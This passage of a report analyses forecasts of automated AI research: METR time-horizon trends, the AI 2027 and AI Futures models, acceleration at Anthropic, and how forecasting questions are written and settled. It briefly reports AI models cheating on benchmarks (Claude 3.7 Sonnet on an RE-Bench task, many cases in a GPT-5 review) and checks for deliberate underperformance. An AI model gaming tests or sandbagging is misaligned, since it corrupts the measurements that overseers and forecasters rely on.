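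Naam's data support this second account. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. A constant delay can also widen the gap temporarily if growth speeds up. With a 12-month delay, the ratio is 3.3 when horizons double every seven months and 10 when they double every 3.6 months. But the ratio should stop rising once the faster growth has lasted as long as the delay, and METR's trend had already steepened in 2024. A better defence of the constant delay is that OpenAI's staff were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of a given length became harder over those months, the figures would understate the improvement.

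Researchers could avoid that problem by running successive models on one fixed set of messy tasks and having people judge the results. If progress on messy tasks lagged progress on tidy ones by a constant delay, the two time horizons would form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. If the messy line were flatter, the delay would grow with every doubling of the horizon. Researchers could also measure the delay by recording when agents reach 80% success on tidy and messy tasks of one, four and sixteen hours.

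The most useful evidence on research judgement would come from repeating Epoch AI's test with a new unpublished method each time, so that no model could already know the answer. METR's test-design task could also settle part of the disagreement soon. At the current rate, time horizons will double about three more times by November 2027. If the best designs are still borderline then, it will be hard to defend the view that real work of that kind lags test results by only a year or so.

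Results on freelance projects and computer use already make a constant delay a reasonable assumption for work with a clear brief and a finished product. There are too few results on inventing methods or choosing what to study to support any particular delay, so adding a year to METR's trend for this kind of work is a guess.

### When tests understate ability

Tests can also make agents look weaker than they are, for example if a model deliberately does badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes checking GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded that it was unlikely, but in the same review it also found many cases of cheating, which raises scores.

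AI agents have done better on some very large software projects than expected from their measured time horizons. Cotra lists a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and the conversion of a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect, but Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on projects specified this precisely. METR's estimate for the best model at the time was 12 hours.

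The browser and compiler projects are unusually well specified for their size. An agent building a compiler can run test programs through it and check the output, so the agent gets clear feedback at every stage. These examples are therefore strong evidence about well-specified work, but only weak evidence about a typical month of office work.

Cotra's argument that long projects can be split up would extend the point to more kinds of work, though not to all of them. The parts of an eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game keep affecting one another, and she suggests that a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may really be a single year-long task. Agents are also cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed plans and records than a human team would tolerate. This might make up for no single agent understanding the whole project.

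Splitting a project makes reliability more important. If a project has ten parts and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, it gets all ten right on the first try only 11% of the time. If a test catches every failure and the agent gets up to three independent attempts at each part, the chance rises to 92%. But agents tend to pass or fail the same task consistently. In the extreme case, where an agent always solves 80% of such parts and never solves the rest, the chance stays at 11% even with retries, unless the agents planning the work can divide it differently.

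## How forecasters get from test scores to a date for automated AI research

Forecasters can use a trend line to estimate when AI agents will reach a one-month time horizon. To predict when AI research will be automated, they must also decide what horizon is long enough, how much extra time agents need for messy work, and how much agents will speed up the development of their successors. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made these choices in unusual detail to support the scenario *AI 2027*. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own estimates.

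Their milestone is the superhuman coder. An AI company with 100 research engineers has one if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 3,000 agents, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents have to write and run the experiments, but people may still choose which ones to run.

### Extending the time horizon

In the first of their two methods, they estimate how many times the best 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, must double to reach the level of a superhuman coder. Lifland thought agents would need to handle six-month tasks in real work. He raised this to ten working years on METR's tasks because they are tidier and METR times them with people new to the project. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was about a month and a half. He pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only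 about 90 minutes on the same tasks, so agents might outperform people well before the agents' horizons reached years.

The forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, as a compromise between the long-term trend and the faster recent one. They then added about four months for agents to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they have released.

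A computer program draws a value for each input from its distribution, works out the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The dates together form the forecast.

### When each doubling is easier than the last

The program also draws the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling takes the same time, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. If the first doubling takes D and each later one takes g times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

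D(1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g).

With D at 4.5 months and g at 0.9, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.0 months, and so on. These are the waits from March 2025, before any adjustment for speed, cost or unreleased models:

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings | Each 10% shorter | All equal | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hours (about 1.5 working months) | 10 | 29 months | 45 months | 72 months |
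| 10 working years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 working years | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the choice of target barely changes the forecast date. Raising the target from 10 years to 1,200 years adds four months, because even infinitely many doublings, starting with one of 4.5 months, take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, in total. The time horizon on that curve becomes infinite in December 2028. On the ordinary exponential curve, it reaches 256 hours that month.

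Lifland and Jurkovic had two kinds of evidence that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. The measured trend had steepened in 2024, though this was based on few data points. Going from one-month to two-month tasks also seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also considered the argument that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon, but recognized that METR measures an agent's success rate without comparing it with a person's. A system could therefore outperform everyone on ten-year tasks, fail most of them, and still have a finite horizon.

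### Starting from a finished benchmark

The second method begins with RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of its seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They counted the rest as saturated at an average score of 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts. They fitted an S-curve to past record scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

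The forecasters then listed the abilities that an agent with that score would still lack, and estimated how long each would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Their medians, in months, were:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
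| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Most of these figures are educated guesses. To estimate the gap for work without ready-made tests, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges and got an interval of 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic had some data for the same gap from METR, whose results showed that agents' best success rate on messier tasks matched their rate on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier for short tasks and 7 months earlier for tasks over an hour. Most of the gaps still have no benchmark that could show when agents cross them.

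The two methods, and each forecaster's overall judgement, gave these medians and 80% intervals for the first superhuman coder:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

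The *AI 2027* scenario has the superhuman coder arriving in 2027, which was among the most likely single years in every version of the model. The distributions have long tails on the late side, so their medians can fall years after their peaks, and nobody's overall median was 2027.

### How the forecast shortens itself

Both methods include a feedback term because better agents speed up AI research, which brings still better agents sooner. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI makes research on algorithms m times as fast, overall progress is (1 + m)/2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland expected m to be about 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

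Suppose the milestone is 40 months away at the old pace and m starts at 1.1. The method lets m − 1 grow by a constant percentage for each month's worth of progress. Taking the speed at the middle of each stretch gives:

| Stretch of progress | Speed of algorithm research (m) | Overall pace | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 months' worth | 1.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 months |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.3 | 8.0 months |
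| Third | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.7 months |
| Fourth | 5.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 months |

The speed-up shortens the 40 months to 26. Most of the reduction comes near the end, when agents are close to the milestone, so the result depends heavily on how early the speed-up begins.

A coding mistake in the published program made m grow too early, so that halfway to the milestone it was 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. In the example, the mistake shortens the wait from 26 months to 21. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed it in December 2025 and estimated that it had made their median about nine months too early.

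More fundamentally, the model ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that doubling the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress, although discoveries become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. After criticism from Peter Johnson, Lifland corrected this in May 2025, a month after publication. The correction alone added 13 months to the first method's median and 8 months to the second's. He also replaced the fixed chance that the shrinking-doublings curve applied from the start with one that rises at longer time horizons. All his changes together moved the first median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second from December 2028 to March 2030.

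### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model still extends METR's trend, but it ties progress to the supply of researchers, computing power and AI labour. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human's taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary.

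With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder, while the old time-horizon method gave January 2027. About two of the five years of difference came from smaller speed-ups by AI before the milestone, including the effect of diminishing returns. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the limited supply of computing power for experiments, and revised estimates of the trend each added about one year. Better modelling changed the forecasters' views more than new data did. Lifland had guarded against this kind of error in April by setting his overall median at 2030, later than the result of either method available then.

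The new model kept the parameter g, renaming it the "doubling difficulty growth factor". In this model, g applies to the amount of progress needed for each doubling, and the feedback then determines how long that progress takes. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, objected in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing g alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks researchers have defined the time horizon too loosely to determine g precisely.

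Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's builders, also said he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. With his inputs, replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using a four-month doubling time with the plain exponential changed the date to 2030. He kept the trend because he considered it the best single source of evidence, but he would have preferred to extrapolate "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

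His concern is hard to dismiss, because a few years of time-horizon data aren't enough to distinguish a g of 0.9 from a g of 1. The two curves differ by only about four months after the first five doublings, but by 16 months after ten. A forecaster using either curve should therefore report the dates for both, since the data don't settle which value of g is right and a single median would hide that choice.

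### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest, so people get through the work 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%.

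Automation follows an S-curve in effective compute, which is computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software S:

f = σ(v(log CS − log E)).

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads. Efficiency then improves at the rate

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β).

L is the number of human researchers, and α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing power help. The 1 − f term creates a feedback loop, since more automation means more labour, which raises S and so raises f again. The last factor accounts for diminishing returns, and a larger β makes each further improvement harder.

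Kwa assumed that in January 2026 computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Under his range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation requires 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, which would take 7 to 20 months at that pace. Going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, before allowing for feedback, diminishing returns or slower growth in computing power. His median date for 99% automation was 2032.

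That date is close to the AI Futures Model's, even though Kwa made three deliberately cautious assumptions. He assumed that time horizons don't accelerate by themselves, that AI never fully automates the last tasks, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for the tasks that still need people. The agreement only modestly supports a date in the early 2030s, because Kwa took many of his inputs from other forecasters' models. He also thinks his model probably can't be tested against past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

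Both Kwa and Kokotajlo wanted better measurements of uplift, but these have become harder to get. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its randomised trial with software developers became unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on a single task no longer measured how much work they got done.

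### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR looked for the speed-up at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times.

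The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can check the index but not most of METR's case for the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

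Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up for researchers. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four- to ninefold. Diminishing returns raise this further, to perhaps tenfold.

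Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and wording, and noted that people judge their own speed-up badly. If the tenfold figure is right, Kwa's model predicted too slow a rise in automation. A tenfold speed-up requires 90% automation. Even at its fastest setting, starting from 50% in January 2026 and ignoring feedback, the model doesn't reach 90% until spring 2027.

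Timing also matters for safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The medians move into 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the inputs used by Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. His median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher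 had been around the end of 2028. Now all of them expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
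| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method, filtering, discards the simulation runs that got the present wrong and forecasts from the rest. This is reasonable when a good share of the runs remain. Here the remaining runs depend on inputs that were unlikely under the model, and a model that assigned the present such a low probability may have the wrong structure as well as the wrong inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch without reaching strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the filtered dates became later.

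The methods agree fairly well, but they share most of their evidence. They depend largely on one company's figures from little more than a year, and some rely on its staff's self-reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Including the internal models makes a faster rate the better explanation.

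### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may also have sped up by buying more computing power for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the rate of progress then takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power is fixed, but only twice as much if research computing power also doubles. Once he allows for this, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to below half.

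METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but training a model and testing research ideas are different uses of computing power. Tadepalli's argument implies that progress will be harder to speed up further once a company can't expand its research computing power as fast as its AI labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how laboratories divide their computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. Several years of those figures would make his claim much easier to test.

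Another possible explanation is that Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the public capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025. If so, including every developer would lower the estimated acceleration, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up is already in the baseline. METR's estimate does fall, to 1.4, when every developer is included.

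If this explanation is right, Anthropic's pace will stay near twice the old rate, whereas the AI Futures Model predicts that it will keep climbing. Another year of index scores should help show which is correct. Until then, the November evidence justifies dates earlier than the 2032 given by Kwa's model. But the February 2027 date from the filtered runs holds only if AI caused most of the speed-up and the feedback continues at full strength.

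### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he has become much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress after full automation keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

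An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop that strengthens itself even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more effective research, and that research has to make AI more capable. Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about the first link, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. For the second link, the findings are evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large speed-up, but a shortage could still slow research later. The third link looks only a little stronger to him than it did before.

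The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model addressed the same question with a series like the one for time horizons, counting doublings in research speed after full automation. It assumed that only research taste kept improving. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone would not cause an explosion. In 38% of runs, the doublings became shorter. The forecasters have since concluded that this version underestimated AI's contribution to research, so the 38% figure is out of date, but their conclusion does not provide a new one.

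Davidson was less convinced of an explosion than Lifland and his colleagues seemed to be, but he expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it accelerated no further.

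## How forecasting questions are written and settled

Even after a company announces a superhuman AI researcher, forecasters may disagree about whether the system is one. A question about a benchmark score should be easier to settle, but only if its rules cover everything that could change the result. The question's writer has to specify the version of the test, who runs it, which AI systems count, what help and spending they are allowed, the deadline, and what happens if the test is no longer available.

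### A question written out in full

In the invented Errand-100 example, Ana gave a 20% chance that the record would reach 80% by the end of 2027, Ben gave 60%, and the record ended at 78%. Suppose the benchmark's maintainers measured that 78%, but the agent's developer reported 81%, and the question had no rule for which figure counts. If the organiser accepts the developer's figure, Ana's penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.64 and Ben's falls from 0.36 to 0.16, which reverses their ranking.

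A fuller version of the question would be "What will be the highest score on Errand-100 by any AI system released by the end of 2027?", with these rules:

| Rule | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| The score is the percentage of the 100 tasks in version 1.0 that the system completes in full. | The maintainers replace 15 tasks in July, or a developer gives credit for half-finished tasks. |
| Only tests run by the Errand-100 maintainers count. | A developer reports 81% and the maintainers measure 78%. |
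| The public must be able to use the system by the release deadline. | A company announces a record for a model that only its staff can use. |
| The system may use any scaffold, but it gets one attempt per task and can't see the scoring program. | A system makes five attempts and submits the best. |
| Computing for the whole test may cost at most $2,000. | A company spends $200,000 to gain three points. |
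| The release deadline is 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, and the maintainers must publish the score by 31 March 2028. | A model comes out in late December and its test finishes in January. |
| The maintainers' published figure on 31 March 2028 is final, including any corrections for cheating or contamination. | Someone discovers in May that the winner had memorised some answers. |
| If the maintainers stop testing new systems on version 1.0 before December 2027, the organiser cancels the question. | Forecasters disagree about whether the last score stands or version 2.0 takes over. |
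| A named judge who has made no forecast decides anything these rules leave open. | Ana and Ben each argue for the reading that favours them. |

A deadline's time zone can be unclear. When AI Futures Project announced that its 2026 survey would close at the end of the day "anywhere on Earth", a reader questioned what that meant, and the time zones in the reader's comment were up to 26 hours apart.

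### What went wrong in the 2025 survey

AI Digest published detailed rules for its 2025 survey, but several questions still had problems. OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks, changed while its question was open. Greg Burnham, quoted by Epoch AI, said that a July 2025 update changed most of the tasks, that the maintainers later updated 10% of the instructions, and that 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score therefore came from partly different tests.

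Epoch AI first reported a final OSWorld score of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. This moved the record from below the human baseline of 72.4%, which was set by students, to just above it. It also changed the correct answer on Manifold, a prediction-market website that ran copies of the survey questions. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* settled on the range from 70% to 80%, while the earlier score would have fallen in the range below.

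AI Digest avoided this problem on Cybench, the hacking test, by fixing the question to the 40 tasks in the original paper. But Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* still had a gap between two answer ranges, one ending at 85% and the next starting at 87.5%. A single run on 40 tasks can't produce a score in that gap, but an average over several runs could be 86%.

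The RE-Bench question asked for the best score on the original seven machine-learning tasks. The organisers settled it at 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. Leaving out two tasks also changes the highest achievable average, because the maximum score varies by task. By the survey's estimates, the average maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but between 1.54 and 2.03 for five, depending on which two are missing.

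For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the starting figure of 24% for OpenAI's o3 came from OpenAI, but the final figure of 40.7% came from Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored at most about 18.7%. The year's progress was about 17 percentage points using both testers' figures, or 22 using only Epoch AI's. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions, which is another reason to prefer an outside tester.

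#### Attempts and spending

A fair limit on an AI system's attempts depends on what people can see while doing the same tasks. On RE-Bench, people can check their scores as they work, so Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* lets an AI system make many attempts and keep the best. The record at the end of 2024 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet making 128 half-hour attempts at each task, at an estimated cost of $1,300. On SWE-bench Verified, programmers can't see the hidden tests, so AI Digest did not count o3's 71.7%, which was the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's review still gives 71.7% as the starting score for forecasters who answered after the o3 announcement.

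The surveys also cap an agent's spending on computing at what it would cost to pay people for the same result. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copied from the 2026 survey, explains how to calculate the cap. If a test has four tasks that people would do for $20, $40, $100 and $500, and an agent solves half of them, the judge adds up the cheapest half, which comes to $60. For each of the two unsolved tasks, the judge adds the highest cost in that half, $40, as if a person had spent that much before giving up. The agent may therefore use up to $140 of computing.

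This is fairer than a flat limit but harder to apply, because few developers publish their costs and someone has to estimate the human costs. For this reason, AI Digest marked o3's 24% score on FrontierMath as unconfirmed. The figure was the organisers' best guess at what the model would have scored within the limit.

#### A category disappears

Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. In April 2025 the company replaced the framework behind those ratings. The ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy had already risen by then, so the organisers settled those two questions as "yes". They could not settle the question about persuasion because the new framework had no category for it.

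The fourth question was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, AI Digest said it would have to call the result ambiguous because the new framework tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the result as "yes" in its final review, saying that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition. A forecaster who gave the median forecast of 30% would receive a squared penalty of 0.49 for a "yes" and none if the question were cancelled. A rule written beforehand could have specified whether a "high" rating under a later framework counted.

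Whoever makes rulings like this should have no stake in them. Eli Lifland decided how to settle and score the 2025 questions, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project competed under their own names. The 2026 rules again give him the final decision. Naming him makes clear who is responsible, but a judge from an organisation with nobody competing in the survey would be safer.

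#### Out-of-date starting figures

A question's background information can mislead people even when its settlement rules are perfect. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue times 12. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024.

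Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the newer one. The result was $30.4 billion, so about a third of that person's error came from using the old figure and the rest from unexpectedly fast growth.

The Cybench question had a similar fault. It gave the record as 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Organisers can limit the effect of such errors by dating every starting figure and naming its source.

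The revenue question also needed a new ruling when xAI bought the social network X, whose advertising income has little to do with AI. AI Digest decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately.

### Will anyone publish a score?

A model can be good enough to set a record without anybody publishing its result. Forecasters therefore have to predict what testers and developers will do, as well as what AI systems can do. Let q be the chance that the best system gets a published score in time, a the chance that this score is at least 80%, and b the chance that some other system reaches 80% if the best one has no published score. Then

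P(the question settles at 80% or more) = qa + (1 − q)b.

With q at 60%, a at 70% and b at 20%, the answer is 50%. A forecaster who forgot about publication would say 70%.

Many respondents thought laboratories might withhold a high score on Cybench because it would look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability and bring scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual result was 82%. Based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, Epoch AI guesses that they overestimated laboratories' reluctance to publish and paid too little attention to existing trends.

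The worry was reasonable, since in May 2025 AI Digest still had no public Cybench score for o3 and had to infer its ability from OpenAI's private hacking tests. But developers can also have an incentive to publish scores. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, so a forecaster could be fairly confident of seeing new scores on that test.

Question writers can separate the two predictions by asking an extra question, such as "Will any of these five companies publish a Cybench score for a model released after June?" If the answer is no, a low record on the main question is weak evidence of poor hacking ability.

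METR has less reason than a developer to hide results, but its coverage is irregular. It warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and may skip a release. After the May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without time horizons.

The date an estimate is published can greatly change the answer to a question. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes, on 19 December 2025. Had it published two weeks later, the highest published estimate at the end of the year would have been 162 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Estimates for two other 2025 models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, were not published until February 2026.

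A separate deadline for measurement solves most of this problem. A Manifold market did this by using the highest score on record on 30 April 2026 for any model released by February. The doubling-time question lets the judge include a 2026 model that METR tests later, provided the delay gives the model no unfair advantage, such as a scaffold that didn't exist in 2026. Questions with a fixed deadline are easier to forecast because forecasters don't have to guess what a judge will allow.

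News can also arrive while people are still answering. The Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on time horizons on 20 April 2026, and METR published a new record on 8 May, near the end of the survey period. Earlier and later respondents were effectively starting from different records. AI Digest had the same problem when OpenAI announced o3, so it reported forecasts made before and after the announcement separately.

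### When the test becomes too easy

Even a question with complete rules fails if its test can no longer measure the best systems. METR released its enlarged suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. The warning about measurements above 16 hours followed in May.

That limit fell near the bottom of the range Cotra expected for the 2026 record. Her whole range, from the 20th percentile to the 80th, lay inside the 95% interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An organiser could still have settled the question using METR's central estimate, but with a measurement that uncertain, chance would have largely decided who came closest.

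A question's answer ranges can be too low even when its benchmark is still hard enough. The top range in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 30% to 100%, and traders gave it an 89% chance. Someone expecting 35% and someone expecting 90% would have picked the same answer. Manifold opened a replacement with five ranges above 35%. The replacement could still use FrontierMath because the benchmark had plenty of unsolved problems.

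Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* requires a score of 95% and cancels the market if the benchmark is "substantially modified", but doesn't specify how many tasks would have to change. Its four answers are the quarters of 2026, so none applies if no model reaches 95% that year. A threshold near 100% may also be out of reach for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of the problems.

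### Successor suites, indices and real-world events

A question can move to a harder test when the old one saturates. The 2026 doubling-time question allows this if METR releases "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement, but to apply that rule to METR's November update, the judge has to decide whether the new suite's eight-hour tasks are about as hard as the old ones.

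Small differences between task suites can change how a question settles. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged suite. The question "Did any model released in 2025 reach five hours?" would settle as "no" on the original suite and "yes" on the enlarged one.

Asking for a growth rate doesn't fully remove the problem. A trader on the doubling-time market pointed out that the January revision raised late-2025 horizons, so growth measured from them looks slower. In a simplified example, if the horizon rises to 27 hours over a year, the doubling time is 4.8 months when measured from the old starting figure and 5.1 months from the revised one, and the market puts those in different answer ranges.

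Testers can help by running the same models on both suites, but they don't always have the time or access. In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. A single conversion factor between the suites wouldn't have worked either, because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is less affected when a single test saturates, but its publisher may recalculate the whole scale. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the official score Epoch AI reports at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the judge may convert them to the old scale or call the result ambiguous. A stricter rule could specify the conversion in advance. For example, if Epoch AI moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 130 to 230 and GPT-5 from 150 to 270, each old point would equal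 two new ones, and a new score of 310 would count as 170.

Real-world measures such as revenue and public opinion can't saturate the way benchmarks can, and they are closer to what most people care about. But they depend on much more than AI ability. For example, a company can raise its revenue by cutting prices, hiring salespeople or buying another business.

Forecasting questions also need precise definitions. The 2025 survey asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The starting figure was 0.38% or 0.45%, depending on which months of 2024 were averaged, and the final figure of about 0.625% also depended on the period chosen.

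For a question lasting a year or less, a fixed version of a test with many unsolved tasks is usually the best choice, because forecasters know exactly what they are predicting. For a question lasting several years, an index is safer than a single suite, provided the rules specify how to convert its scores. Real-world questions, such as those about revenue or use, work best alongside either one, because the organiser could not tell from a benchmark question alone that scores had risen as expected but revenue or use had not.

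## How probabilities are obtained from forecasters and combined

The organiser of a forecast has to choose whom to ask for probabilities, how to ask, and how to combine their answers, and each choice can change the forecast.

### Four question formats

An organiser who wants Ana's views on Errand-100 can ask for them in four ways:

| Format | Question | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for a fixed year | How likely is a score of 80% by the end of 2028? | 50% |
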